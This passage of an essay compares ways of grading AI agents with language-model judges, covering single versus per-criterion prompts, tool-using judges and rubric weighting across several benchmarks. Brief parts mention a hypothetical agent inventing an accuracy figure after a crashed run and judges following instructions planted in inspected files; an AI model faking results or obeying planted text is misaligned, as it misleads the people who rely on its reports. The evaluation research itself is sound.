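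Even for this one submission, a similar total is fairly weak evidence, because a judge that is too generous on one branch and too strict on another can reach the right total by luck. A reader also can't tell from a branch score of 0.6 which requirements the agent missed. The judge also has to decide how much each part of the branch counts, unless the merged text includes the weights.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, make a broader case for a single prompt. Their study, from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a model to score open-ended work:

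- **Single rubric:** the model receives the whole scoring guide in one prompt and returns one score.
- **List of items:** the model judges each item in a separate request, and the score is the number of items met.
- **Criteria decomposition:** another model first turns the scoring guide into a hierarchy of criteria, and a program adjusts their weights on artificial examples.
- **Metaprompting:** another model rewrites the guide in more detail.
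- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy tunes the prompt on artificial examples.

The researchers measured error as the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. The single prompt was usually the most accurate, and the hierarchy was worse wherever they tried it. On HarmBench, a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1 had an error of 9.8% with the single prompt and 23.5% with the hierarchy. On school essays, GPT-4.1 did almost equally well with both (13.4% and 13.6%), but GPT-4o's error rose from 11.9% with the single prompt to 15.5% with the hierarchy.

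These results don't show that requirement trees are a bad idea. The experts gave each essay one overall mark, so a model that does the same follows their procedure, whereas a weighted sum of criteria measures something slightly different. PaperBench's human graders judged individual leaves and gave no overall impression for the judge to match. A model also generated the RAND study's hierarchies, which had six or nine subcriteria in all, while people wrote PaperBench's.

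The comparison with the list of items is more relevant. Dev and colleagues tested it on 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items, and on 70 agent trajectories. In each trajectory, an agent tried to order a DNA sequence through a company's programming interface, and a biologist had scored the attempt from 0 to 6. The table shows the errors, again as a percentage of the scale.

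| Judge | Biology answers, single prompt | Biology answers, one request per item | Agent trajectories, single prompt | Agent trajectories, one request per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

On the biology answers, splitting helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models do poorly when given many criteria at once. Splitting also seemed to work better on longer lists, although very few questions had more than 16 items.

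On the trajectories, the single prompt did better with all five models. With GPT-4.1, it was off by about a quarter of a point on average, compared with half a point for separate requests. This part of the study is the closest to grading agents, but the sample is small and the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap for every model. The study also tested each method against a weaker judge, not against the other methods. None of the five was a reasoning model like o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering. I would therefore not rely on the result for a current judge without a new test.

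### Separate verdicts from one request

A judge can grade several requirements together by reading the submission once and returning a separate verdict for each. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) graded research answers this way in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. They put between 16 and 77 criteria in each request, so 15,736 scores took 400 requests. They grouped the criteria so that the judge would have the complete answer as context for each score. Making fewer requests is a stronger reason, because a separate request for each criterion could also include the complete answer.

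In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch made a separate request for each criterion the default, partly to avoid the halo effect. Later that year, their *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared this with judging all the criteria in one request. Three inexpensive models each gave about 5,000 verdicts on 1,021 texts, including chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies, first with one request per criterion and then with one request per text. The criteria were worded the same way both times. The table shows the cost of separate requests relative to joint ones, and the change in accuracy when the judge saw all the criteria together.

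| Judge | Relative cost of separate requests | Accuracy change with joint requests (points) | The same without the essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.82 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.79 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.23 | +0.3 | +1.2 |

Joint grading was clearly better only on essays by language learners, where Luna and Gemini each gained about six points. Luna did poorly on this task either way, with its accuracy rising from 14% to 20%. On the two datasets of yes-or-no criteria, which most resemble the leaves of a requirement tree, the methods were within five points of each other in all six comparisons. The average accuracy therefore gives little support to the fear that criteria graded together would distort one another's grades.

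Separate grading took 4.9 times as many requests but cost less than twice as much, because most of the cost came from the judge's reasoning and explanation for each verdict, which both methods require. Prompt caching, where a provider charges less for the opening of a prompt if it has recently processed the same opening, also lowered the cost for two of the models. The saving would have been larger if the prompts had given the text before the criterion. Because the criterion came first, requests about the same text shared only the general instructions, and nearly every request to Luna was billed in full for the text. SimpleJudge's prompt is better suited to caching because it puts the paper and the files before the requirement.

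Joint requests could save much more for agent work than they did in this test, because the submissions are long. If each request covered ten leaves that need the same files, SimpleJudge would read about 5 million tokens per submission instead of 50 million, although it would still write findings for every leaf.

Judging criteria alone and judging them in groups can give similar average accuracy but many different individual verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the verdicts that models gave on medical chatbot conversations when they saw each criterion alone and when they saw up to ten together. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on 88.7% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. The second figure is much lower because even a one-in-nine chance of a change per criterion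 will usually change at least one verdict in a group of ten. The changes weren't random noise, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task. Reordering the criteria could also change a verdict.

The study treats the separate verdict as correct but has no human labels to confirm this, so it shows that grouping changes verdicts, not whether it makes them worse. The comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch suggests that many of the changes cancel out. Luna was more accurate with separate requests on 214 texts, more accurate with joint requests on 236, and equally accurate on the rest. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs. Changes in both directions may matter little for an agent's average score over many tasks, but they matter more to a developer who wants to know whether the agent met a particular requirement.

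Other evidence favours separate requests. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites a study of essay scoring and instruction following in which separate requests tended to improve agreement with human graders, while more complex rubrics reduced it. Separate grading also loses fewer verdicts when a request fails. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, nine failed requests to DeepSeek lost nine verdicts with separate grading, while five failed requests lost 24 with joint grading. If 50 leaves were graded together, one failed request would lose all 50 verdicts unless the program retried it.

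The same test included a much cheaper kind of judge, a decision model, which always judges criteria together. It returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. One such model, Jev, judged all nine datasets for 6 cents, while the three language models cost between $1.84 and $20.59 with a separate request for each criterion. Jev was right on 81.0% of the criteria for chemistry answers, ahead of all three language models, and on 77.1% of those for health chatbots, where the language models ranged from 70.4% to 79.6%. But Jev gives no findings for a person to check, and its results may not carry over to code repositories, which are far longer than the essays and chat replies in the test.

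Grouping leaves is harder when judging repositories than when judging short texts. When the whole text fits into the prompt, every criterion has the same evidence. SimpleJudge selects files for each leaf, so a joint request has to include the files for the whole group, and the files for unrelated leaves may not fit in the context. Leaves of the same type under the same parent are natural to group because they often concern the same part of the code. Even then, one file ranking has to work for several leaves, and if it omits an important file, the judge may get every verdict in the group wrong instead of one.

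## Judges that search the files and logs themselves

An agent judge, unlike SimpleJudge, has tools for finding its own evidence. Depending on the design, it can open files, search a log or query a database before it decides. Zhuge and colleagues introduced the idea as Agent-as-a-Judge and used it to grade the DevAI tasks.

### One requirement, step by step

One requirement of DevAI's speech task is that the program's recognition accuracy "is saved in `results/metrics/recognition_accuracy.txt`". The judge checks it in five steps, each with its own module:

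1. **Graph:** the judge maps the project, including its files, its modules and the dependencies between them.
2. **Locate:** a language model receives the folder structure and the requirement, and returns the paths of up to five relevant files. Here it would return the accuracy file and perhaps the script that writes it.
3. **Read:** the judge opens these files. The module handles 33 formats, including code, images, videos and documents.
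4. **Retrieve:** a model looks through the trajectory for the latest steps in which the agent ran, loaded or saved these files, and notes any errors or warnings.
5. **Ask:** a model receives the collected evidence and the requirement, and answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" with a short justification that refers to specific code, data or output.

Suppose the file contains the number 0.87. The first three steps show that the file exists and holds a plausible accuracy. The fourth might show that the training run crashed and the agent then typed the number in by hand. The trajectory would then show where the figure came from, but the judge would still have to decide whether an invented figure counts as "recognition accuracy". None of the modules runs the agent's code, so if the trajectory is missing or unclear, the judge can't repeat the experiment to check the number.

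### Eight modules, of which five survived

Zhuge and colleagues originally designed eight modules. To find out which ones helped, they added them one at a time and graded OpenHands, one of the three agent systems that had attempted DevAI. They measured the alignment rate, the percentage of requirements on which the judge's verdict matched the one agreed on by three human graders.

| Module added | What it does | Alignment rate (%) | Kept |
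|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Gives the verdict | 65.03 | yes |
| Graph | Maps the project | 75.95 | yes |
| Read | Opens files | 82.24 | yes |
| Locate | Picks out the files a requirement refers to | 90.44 | yes |
| Search | Finds related snippets of code | 86.06 | no |
| Retrieve | Finds relevant steps in the trajectory | 90.16 | yes |
| Planning | Chooses the judge's next actions | 88.52 | no |
| Memory | Stores earlier verdicts | 87.97 | no |

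The deciding module by itself did little better than a judge that always answered "unsatisfied", which would have scored 57% because OpenHands met about 43% of the requirements. Letting the judge also map the project, read files and locate the right ones added a total of 25 percentage points. The gain from each step depends partly on the order in which the steps were added, since locating a file helps little if the judge can't open it.

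Search, which gave the judge the three code snippets that best matched the requirement, lowered the alignment rate by more than four points. Two other search methods did no better than the judge without search. Zhuge and colleagues think the projects were too small to need search. The code OpenHands saved averaged fewer than 100 lines per task, and the model could usually read a whole project at once, so selecting snippets could leave out relevant code without making the input much shorter. The researchers expect search to be more useful in larger projects.

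Planning made the judge less consistent, because different plans led it to collect different evidence. Without planning, the judge is less of an agent than its name suggests, since it chooses which files to read but otherwise follows a mostly fixed sequence.

Memory was meant to help because DevAI's requirements build on one another. A judge checking the preprocessing, for example, could use its earlier finding that the dataset loads correctly. But a wrong verdict in memory becomes false evidence for the next requirement, so errors can accumulate. Zhuge and colleagues also suspect that a judge that remembers passing one requirement may be too ready to pass the next, even if the first verdict was correct. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the alignment rate was only about half a point lower with memory than in the step before, a difference of two requirements out of 365.

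The results are from 2024, and a current model might gain more from planning or less from a map of the project. Zhuge and colleagues also chose the modules using the same OpenHands verdicts they report, which probably makes the final OpenHands figure slightly too favourable.

### With and without the trajectory

The DevAI judge can work in two settings. In the black-box setting, it receives only the files the agent left behind, so it cannot use the retrieval module. In the grey-box setting, it also receives the trajectory, including the cost and time of each step.

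Retrieval changed the alignment rate by only one requirement for OpenHands, but added about three points for each of the other two systems. The way the judge shortens a long trajectory also affects alignment. For GPT-Pilot, alignment was 83.88% without the trajectory, 86.61% with the beginning of the trajectory cut off, and 82.51% with the end cut off. The end usually shows the final state of the project, so a judge that doesn't see it may rely on errors the agent later fixed. Within a single step, cutting the middle worked best, because error messages tend to come early in the output, while file paths and exact error locations tend to come near the end.

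Grey-box grading requires a usable log, which many agent systems don't provide. Zhuge and colleagues had to write their own code to record the trajectories, and they describe such data as "nearly inaccessible in practical situations". Anyone who plans to use this method should therefore set up logging before the agent starts work. The trajectory also contains the agent's account of its progress, which may be wrong. To deal with this, the retrieval module's instructions sensibly request errors, warnings and execution results rather than what the agent believed it had done.

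### A tree for the trajectory itself

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) grades the trajectory itself, whereas DevAI uses it as extra evidence about the files. The agent being graded carries out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. A tester who gets in but disrupts the client's services or touches a machine outside the agreed scope has done the job badly, and the end result alone may not reveal this.

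The tree follows PaperBench's model, but its leaves fall into three different categories:

- **Operational objectives** concern what the agent achieved, such as whether it gained a certain level of access.
- **Operational security** concerns how it went about this, for example whether it avoided unnecessary activity on the target machines.
- **Tradecraft and thoroughness** concerns persistence and completeness, such as whether the agent tried several approaches before giving up, or kept looking for further weaknesses after finding one.

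Caldwell and colleagues ran the agent, built on GPT-4.1, in a practice network of five machines. The runs averaged 138 tool calls, and some of the judge models couldn't take in a whole trajectory at once. The judge therefore receives one leaf and tools for navigating the log. It can look up which tools the agent had, view particular calls, search their inputs and outputs, and save notes. The notes let a small model work through a long log without keeping all of it in context. They also avoid the main danger of DevAI's memory module, that a mistake on one leaf spreads to the next, because a separate instance of the judge handles each leaf.

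The judge is not given the leaves' weights. A leaf's weight has no bearing on whether the agent met that requirement, and giving the judge the weight might make it stricter or more lenient on decisive leaves.

The best judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against human verdicts. Some leaves require that the agent did *not* do something, for example that it left an out-of-scope account alone. A judge can fail the agent on such a leaf after finding one violation, but it has to check the entire log before passing it. Several open models passed the agent after seeing no mention of the account in a handful of calls, with more than a hundred others unexamined. Stronger models searched the log for the account's name, which was quicker and more reliable. When a leaf depends on a fixed name like this, an ordinary program could run the search every time and give the judge the results.

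Judging each leaf separately caused another error. One leaf required the agent not to repeat scans for data it already had. Claude Sonnet 4 marked this leaf as failed because the agent had scanned too little. Another leaf already covered that fault, so the agent lost credit twice. Caldwell and colleagues found that wording the requirements more specifically fixed errors of this kind. The human graders hadn't needed the more specific wording because they knew from experience what the requirements meant.

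### Uneven gains from tools

DevAI and PentestJudge each cover one narrow kind of work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agent judges on a wider range, with 516 trajectories from 155 tasks involving web research, file systems, databases and office software. For the last three, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the computer to the state the agent had left it in, so that the judge could query the database or open the finished slides. In most of the benchmark, the judge gave one verdict on the whole task, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well agent judges grade single leaves.

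Two models judged every task with and without tools. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 (out of 100) and DeepSeek-v3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. For GPT-5-mini, the gain was 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on database tasks. Tools probably helped more with PowerPoint because a log of clicks shows little about how a slide looks, whereas a log of database commands already shows most of what happened. Shi and colleagues also tested four more models on three of the seven task categories, and tools helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on file-system tasks, where F1 fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

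A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any, higher than GPT-5-mini scored with them. The software that connects the model to its tools also matters. When Shi and colleagues switched to a framework called ReAct, GPT-5-mini did worse on broad web searches than it had with no tools (51.1 against 60.8).

Allowing more rounds of tool use raised scores, especially when the limit had been low. More reasoning helped less reliably, and GPT-5-mini did better at a medium reasoning setting than at a high one. The researchers sorted DeepSeek's errors by cause. In every category, more than 70% came from misreading what a tool returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from good evidence, and far fewer came from failing to use a tool. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each where it was. The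 judge compared the files, identified both possible readings of the instruction and accepted the agent's reading as "defensible", although the official check required every copy to move. A more precise requirement might have prevented this mistake, but better tools wouldn't have.

A later benchmark, *AgentHorizon*, gives less favourable results. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions within each pair. A judge might see someone competently design a logo with a pentagon when the instruction asked for a triangle. Judges either received the whole recording in one prompt, with up to 300 screenshots, or used tools to inspect the parts they chose. The table gives results for five of the eight models tested both ways, on the harder of the benchmark's two main sets. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the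 accuracy on successful recordings and the accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Whole recording in the prompt | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 70.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 46.8 |

Tools helped four of the eight models and hurt the other four. With tools, GPT-5.5 got better at both accepting good recordings and rejecting bad ones. Qwen 3.6 27B rejected slightly more of the bad recordings but accepted 75% of the good ones, down from 94%. The comparison is imperfect because the models used different tool software and some received their screenshots merged four to an image. Still, Lù and colleagues show that a judge with tools isn't necessarily better, even when the recordings are long.

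In the November 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three models that reason at length but don't collect evidence. They found "no uniform agentic advantage" on three benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two answers. On RM-Bench, an agentic judge called TIR-Judge scored 83.7% and the best model without tools scored 73.9%, but the other four agentic judges scored between 50% and 67%. On JudgeBench, two of the three models without tools scored slightly higher than TIR-Judge.

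This is weak evidence about grading agents. The prompt already contains both answers, so the judge often has little to look up, and You and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks only partly test the search for evidence. The judges were also built on different small models, so it is hard to separate the method's effect from the model's. The comparison does show that extra steps alone don't improve a verdict.

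### When tools repay their cost

A fixed prompt can be enough even for a long trajectory. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models one requirement at a time, together with a complete record of a coding agent's work. The records averaged 49,000 tokens. The best model, GPT-5.4, had a balanced accuracy of 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 90.5% against the final labels, which the researchers set by resolving disagreements between those same annotators. On research reports, which were much shorter, Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly outscored the humans, with 94.7% against 94.5%.

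Weaker models fell much further behind on the coding records. Qwen3.5-27B scored 74.0% overall and 64.7% on requirements about tool use, where the judge often has to check every relevant call. Peng and colleagues had also removed requirements that nobody could settle from the material supplied. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it excluded the cases where an agent judge can help most.

Giving a judge tools may add more time than expense. For the whole DevAI evaluation, the agent judge took 118 minutes and the plain language-model judge took 11. Their costs were similar, $30.58 and $29.63, because the plain judge had to read material that the agent judge could skip. In PentestJudge, grading one trajectory cost between 13 cents and about $14, depending on the model, and the most expensive judge wasn't the most accurate.

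Taken together, the studies suggest deciding leaf by leaf. A fixed prompt is a good default when all the relevant evidence is text and fits comfortably into the model's context, as with a code leaf for a small repository. Tools are worth paying for in three situations:

- The evidence isn't in the text, for example when a leaf concerns the layout of a slide or the current contents of a database.
- The material is too long for the prompt, and a program would have to guess which files matter. A judge with tools can open `run_07.json` and discover that it contains the missing scores.
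- The leaf concerns something that must not have happened anywhere in a long log, provided that the judge actually searches all of it.

Some requirements need neither kind of judge. A short script can check whether an image has the resolution the user asked for, and it will return the same result every time.

You et al. warn that a judge with access to live systems can cause side effects or follow instructions planted in the material it inspects. It should therefore work on a copy of the submission, with only the permissions it needs. Otherwise, a judge that can edit files could change the evidence that the next leaf depends on.

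You et al. recommend starting with a light check and using tools only when the evidence is weak. With a requirement tree, a fixed-prompt judge could first grade every leaf, with "can't tell" as an allowed answer, and an agent judge could then grade the leaves left open. This would avoid most of the agent judge's computation if few leaves need a second look. But it only works if the first judge answers "can't tell" when evidence is missing. If it confidently fails the leaf instead, the leaf never reaches the agent judge, which could have found the evidence. Sending the agent judge a random sample of the confident verdicts as well would show how often this happens.

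## Combining verdicts with weights

When the judge has decided every leaf, a program turns the verdicts into a score. PaperBench uses a weighted average at every level of the tree. If a requirement has n children with scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its own score is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A leaf's score is its verdict, 1 or 0. The program starts with the lowest requirements and works up to the root, whose score is the result for that paper.

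Starace and colleagues weighted requirements by importance, not necessarily by how hard they are to implement, so an easy step can count for more than a difficult one if the paper's claims depend more on the easy step.

Only the ratios between the weights of siblings (requirements under the same parent) matter. Weights of 1, 1 and 2 have the same effect as weights of 10, 10 and 20, and a weight of 3 in one part of the tree may count for far more than a weight of 3 in another. Comparing leaves from different parts requires their effective weights, the share of the whole score that each leaf controls.

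Suppose a leaf has a weight of 1 and the weights under its parent add up to 4. If the leaf's verdict changes from 0 to 1, the parent's score rises by 1/4. If the parent has 2/5 of the weight under its own parent, the score one level up rises by 2/5 of 1/4, or 1/10. The same multiplication repeats at each level up to the root. A leaf's effective weight is therefore its share of the weight under its parent, multiplied by the corresponding share for each requirement above it except the root.

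The effective weights of all the leaves add up to 1, and the root's score is the sum of the effective weights of the leaves whose requirements the agent met.

### A small tree worked through

The table shows a small tree for a replication task. The results branch has twice the weight of each other branch, and the leaves within a branch have equal weights.

| Branch | Weight | Leaves met | Branch score | Effective weight of each leaf | Contribution to the score |
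|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Execution | 1 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 3.125% | 18.75% |
| Results | 2 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Each results leaf has half of the weight in its branch, and the branch has two of the four units of weight at the top level, so the leaf's effective weight is 1/2 × 2/4, or 25%. An execution leaf's effective weight is 1/8 × 1/4, or 3.125%. The agent's score is 43.75%.

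A flat count divides the number of leaves met by the total, so the same verdicts give 8 out of 12, or 66.7%. Because the execution branch has eight of the twelve leaves, it accounts for two-thirds of this score instead of the quarter its author assigned it in the tree.

Now suppose the author splits every execution leaf in two, so that "the model has been trained and evaluated" becomes one leaf for training and one for evaluation. If both halves get the same verdict as the original, the agent meets 12 of 16 execution leaves. The branch still scores 75% and the tree still scores 43.75%, but the flat count rises to 14 out of 20, or 70%, although the agent has done nothing more. Splitting the execution leaves further would push the flat count toward 75%, the score of the execution branch alone.

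Splitting can still change a tree's score when it reveals partial work. If the agent had trained the model but not evaluated it in the two failed cases, it would now meet 14 of the 16 execution leaves, and the tree's score would rise to 46.9%. The increase reflects work the agent did, and the branch can never contribute more than 25 percentage points to the score.

A leaf's depth also affects how much it counts toward the score. Suppose the author adds a leaf directly under the root, with a weight of 1, that requires a README explaining how to run the code. The top-level weights now add up to 5, so the README accounts for 20% of the score. That is as much as the whole code branch and eight times as much as an execution leaf, which now accounts for only 2.5%.

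The PaperBench tree on functional reward encoding has leaves at different depths. The leaf requiring an encoder-decoder network and a policy sits directly under the requirement for the model's architecture, while the leaf about sorting rewards into 32 bins is two levels further down. Both leaves have a weight of 1. If the branch for the encoder-decoder network also had a weight of 1 and were split evenly between encoder and decoder, with four equal leaves under the encoder, the 32-bin leaf would count for an eighth as much as the other leaf. That ratio may be right, but an author who only compares siblings would never check it. Calculating the effective weight of every leaf and reading through the sorted list before using a tree helps authors catch weights they didn't intend.

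### What a PaperBench score consists of

About 44% of PaperBench's leaves concern code, 49% execution and 7% matching results, but these percentages are a poor guide to the score. Every paper counts equally, however many leaves its tree has, so an average leaf in the smallest tree has 28 times the influence of an average leaf in the largest. The largest tree, for the physics paper, holds 45% of all execution leaves. If every leaf counts equally within its paper, the shares become 53% for code, 33% for execution and 14% for results.

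The weights inside the trees change these shares again. The published scores allow a rough estimate of the new shares, because the total must be a weighted average of the scores for the three types of leaf. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results, so its average across those two types must be between 0.7% and 1.8%, however the weight is split between them. It scored 35.4% on code and 21.0% in total, so code must hold between 57% and 59% of the weight.

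The table shows the same calculation for every run with a total above 13%. In the runs marked "full time", Starace and colleagues removed the agent's ability to stop early and prompted it to work one step at a time.

| Agent | Code | Execution | Results | Total | Implied share of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 | 57–59% |
| o1 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 54–68% |
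| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full time | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 57% |
| o1, full time | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 51–56% |
| o1, full time, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 | 53–60% |

Giving code roughly 55% to 60% of the weight fits these runs fairly well. This estimate is inferred from averages and can't be exact, because the mix of leaves differs between papers and an agent may do better on some papers than on others. People who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs also attempted three of the papers. Their best attempts scored 72.4% on code, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on results, for a total of 41.4%, which implies that code has only 40% to 51% of the weight on those papers. Multiplying the weights down each path of the released trees would give the exact share.

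If the estimate is about right, an agent could score more than 50% by writing perfect code for every paper, even if it never ran any of it successfully. When o1 had to work for the full time, its total score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from writing more code that the judge accepted, while its execution score fell slightly and it still matched no results.

If code, execution and results had weights of 1, 1 and 2, as in the small tree above, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total for the same work would fall from 21.0% to about 10%. Neither total is the correct one, because the right weights depend on what the tree is meant to measure. A tree for measuring progress in research engineering can reasonably reward code heavily, while a tree for testing whether an agent can confirm a paper's findings would put more weight on results.

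### Ways of setting the weights

In PaperBench, the share of the score that code receives is a by-product of many small decisions about how to weight sibling requirements. The opposite approach is to fix the totals first. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in a spreadsheet. Its rubric has 129 criteria in 12 categories, and finance experts gave each category a fixed share of the score. The table shows four of the categories, with the share each would have if all criteria counted equally.

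| Category | Criteria | Share with equal counting | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 2.3% | 19% |
| Formulas | 10 | 7.8% | 12% |
| Structure | 27 | 20.9% | 14% |
| Formatting | 36 | 27.9% | 9.5% |

A spreadsheet can be badly formatted in many ways, so a thorough author will write many formatting criteria. If every criterion counted equally, the 36 formatting criteria would make formatting twelve times as important as accuracy. Giving each category a fixed share of the score makes accuracy count twice as much as formatting, and a 37th formatting criterion would only split formatting's 9.5% among more criteria.

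The experts weighted the criteria within each category by importance, using four levels with weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1. The weights are spaced so that failing one criterion at the top level lowers the score more than failing five at the third level. Nine criteria count for 35% of their normal weight because an agent can largely meet them by keeping what was already in the file it received. A criterion's share of the total score is the category's budget times the criterion's fraction of the category's total weight, after any discounts.

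For example, one criterion requires a single date cell to control the model's whole timeline. It has a weight of 5 in the assumptions category, where the discounted weights add up to 11.90 and the budget is 7%, so its share is 5/11.90 × 7%, or 2.94%. Another criterion in the category, with a weight of 1, doesn't apply to some small tasks. When it drops out, the sum falls to 10.90 and the date criterion's share rises to 3.21%, while the category still counts for 7%. Dropping a leaf that doesn't apply is sensible, because marking it as met or failed would raise or lower the agent's score for something the task didn't require.

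Even with budgets, the score can mislead readers. Poeltl and colleagues note that an agent could submit the original file unchanged and generally score around 50%, because many criteria concern structure and format that the file already has. The discount reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so an average score of 90% is much less impressive than it sounds. The benchmark's main measure is a pass rate with its own rule, under which the best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

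Weights can come from a language model as well as from experts. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have a model compare criteria in pairs and choose which matters more for the task. They argue that this is easier than assigning numbers to a whole list at once. The model compares each pair in both orders, and if its answers conflict, the pair counts as a tie. The method records each win as a fixed ratio and each tie as 1 in a matrix. It then uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, a technique Thomas Saaty published in 1977, to find weights whose ratios fit the comparisons as closely as possible. If a win counts as a ratio of 3, and criterion A beats both B and C while B and C tie, the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%.

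The comparisons can contradict one another. A model might rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and no set of weights can satisfy all three. The method measures how inconsistent the matrix is and, if the inconsistency is too high, has the model repeat the comparisons with its earlier answers and reasons in view. The method keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent than the old one. This makes the weights more coherent, although even perfectly consistent comparisons can produce the wrong weights.

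With K criteria, each round takes K × (K − 1) requests, which is 90 for ten criteria but more than 170,000 for the 416 leaves of an average PaperBench tree. A hierarchy would make the method practical because the model would only have to compare siblings, and five siblings need 20 requests.

A hierarchy would also help with overlapping criteria. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a less informative answer wins because three criteria all reward the same recommendation. Their method treats overlapping criteria as ties, which gives them similar weights but doesn't merge them, so three versions of the same criterion can still have up to three times the influence of one. Under one parent, all three would share a single weight.

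Another option is to derive weights from existing expert work. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) built rubrics for financial research from 3,079 reports by Chinese financial institutions. For each type of report, the researchers collected the questions that the experts' analyses repeatedly addressed, such as what advantage a company has over its competitors and whether it can last. Questions that most of the reports address are "consensus" questions. The others are "differentiating" questions, which carry twice the weight because the researchers considered them a better sign of analytical depth.

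Weighting by frequency would have favoured the consensus questions instead. Wang and colleagues point out that a question's frequency isn't the same as its importance. Analysts may repeat a routine question in every report and ask a more revealing one only occasionally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that giving differentiating questions double weight is also a choice. They fixed the weights before looking at the agents' results, so they at least couldn't have picked them to get the ranking they wanted.

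### When the weights change the ranking

When two agents are graded with the same tree, the difference between their overall scores is the weighted sum of the differences between their scores on each branch. Changing the weights can therefore reverse their order only if each agent scores higher than the other on at least one branch.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were in this position in PaperBench's main experiment. Claude was 15.9 points ahead on code, and o1 was 3.9 points ahead on execution. In a tree with only these two branches, o1 would overtake Claude only if code's share of the weight fell below 3.9/(15.9 + 3.9), or about 20%. Claude would therefore stay ahead after any moderate change in the weights.

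The RubricAtlas study tested several weightings on ten agents that wrote financial research reports, keeping the judge's verdicts the same. Wang and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of agents are ordered differently. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the number of reversed pairs can be calculated from tau.

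| Weights (consensus : differentiating) | Kendall's tau with the main ranking (1 : 2) | Pairs reversed | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.73 | 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Rarer questions count more | 0.91 | 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| More frequent questions count more | 0.78 | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Differentiating questions only | 0.87 | 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
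| Consensus questions only | 0.60 | 9 | GLM-5.3 |

Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro accounts for most of the reversals under the last scheme. It scored 67.3 on consensus questions, almost level with GLM-5.3's 67.4, but only 47.8 on differentiating questions, where Claude scored 54.2. It ranks seventh in the main results and second when only the consensus questions count. The three weakest agents were well behind the other seven on both kinds of question and remain at the bottom when either kind is counted alone.

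The middle of the ranking also changes easily, because only 1.5 points separate third place from seventh. A different set of weights can reorder the agents there, but so could a different sample of tasks, so their exact order is not very informative. Claude's first place is more robust to the choice of weights, although its lead of 2.0 points over GLM-5.3 is within the margin of error.

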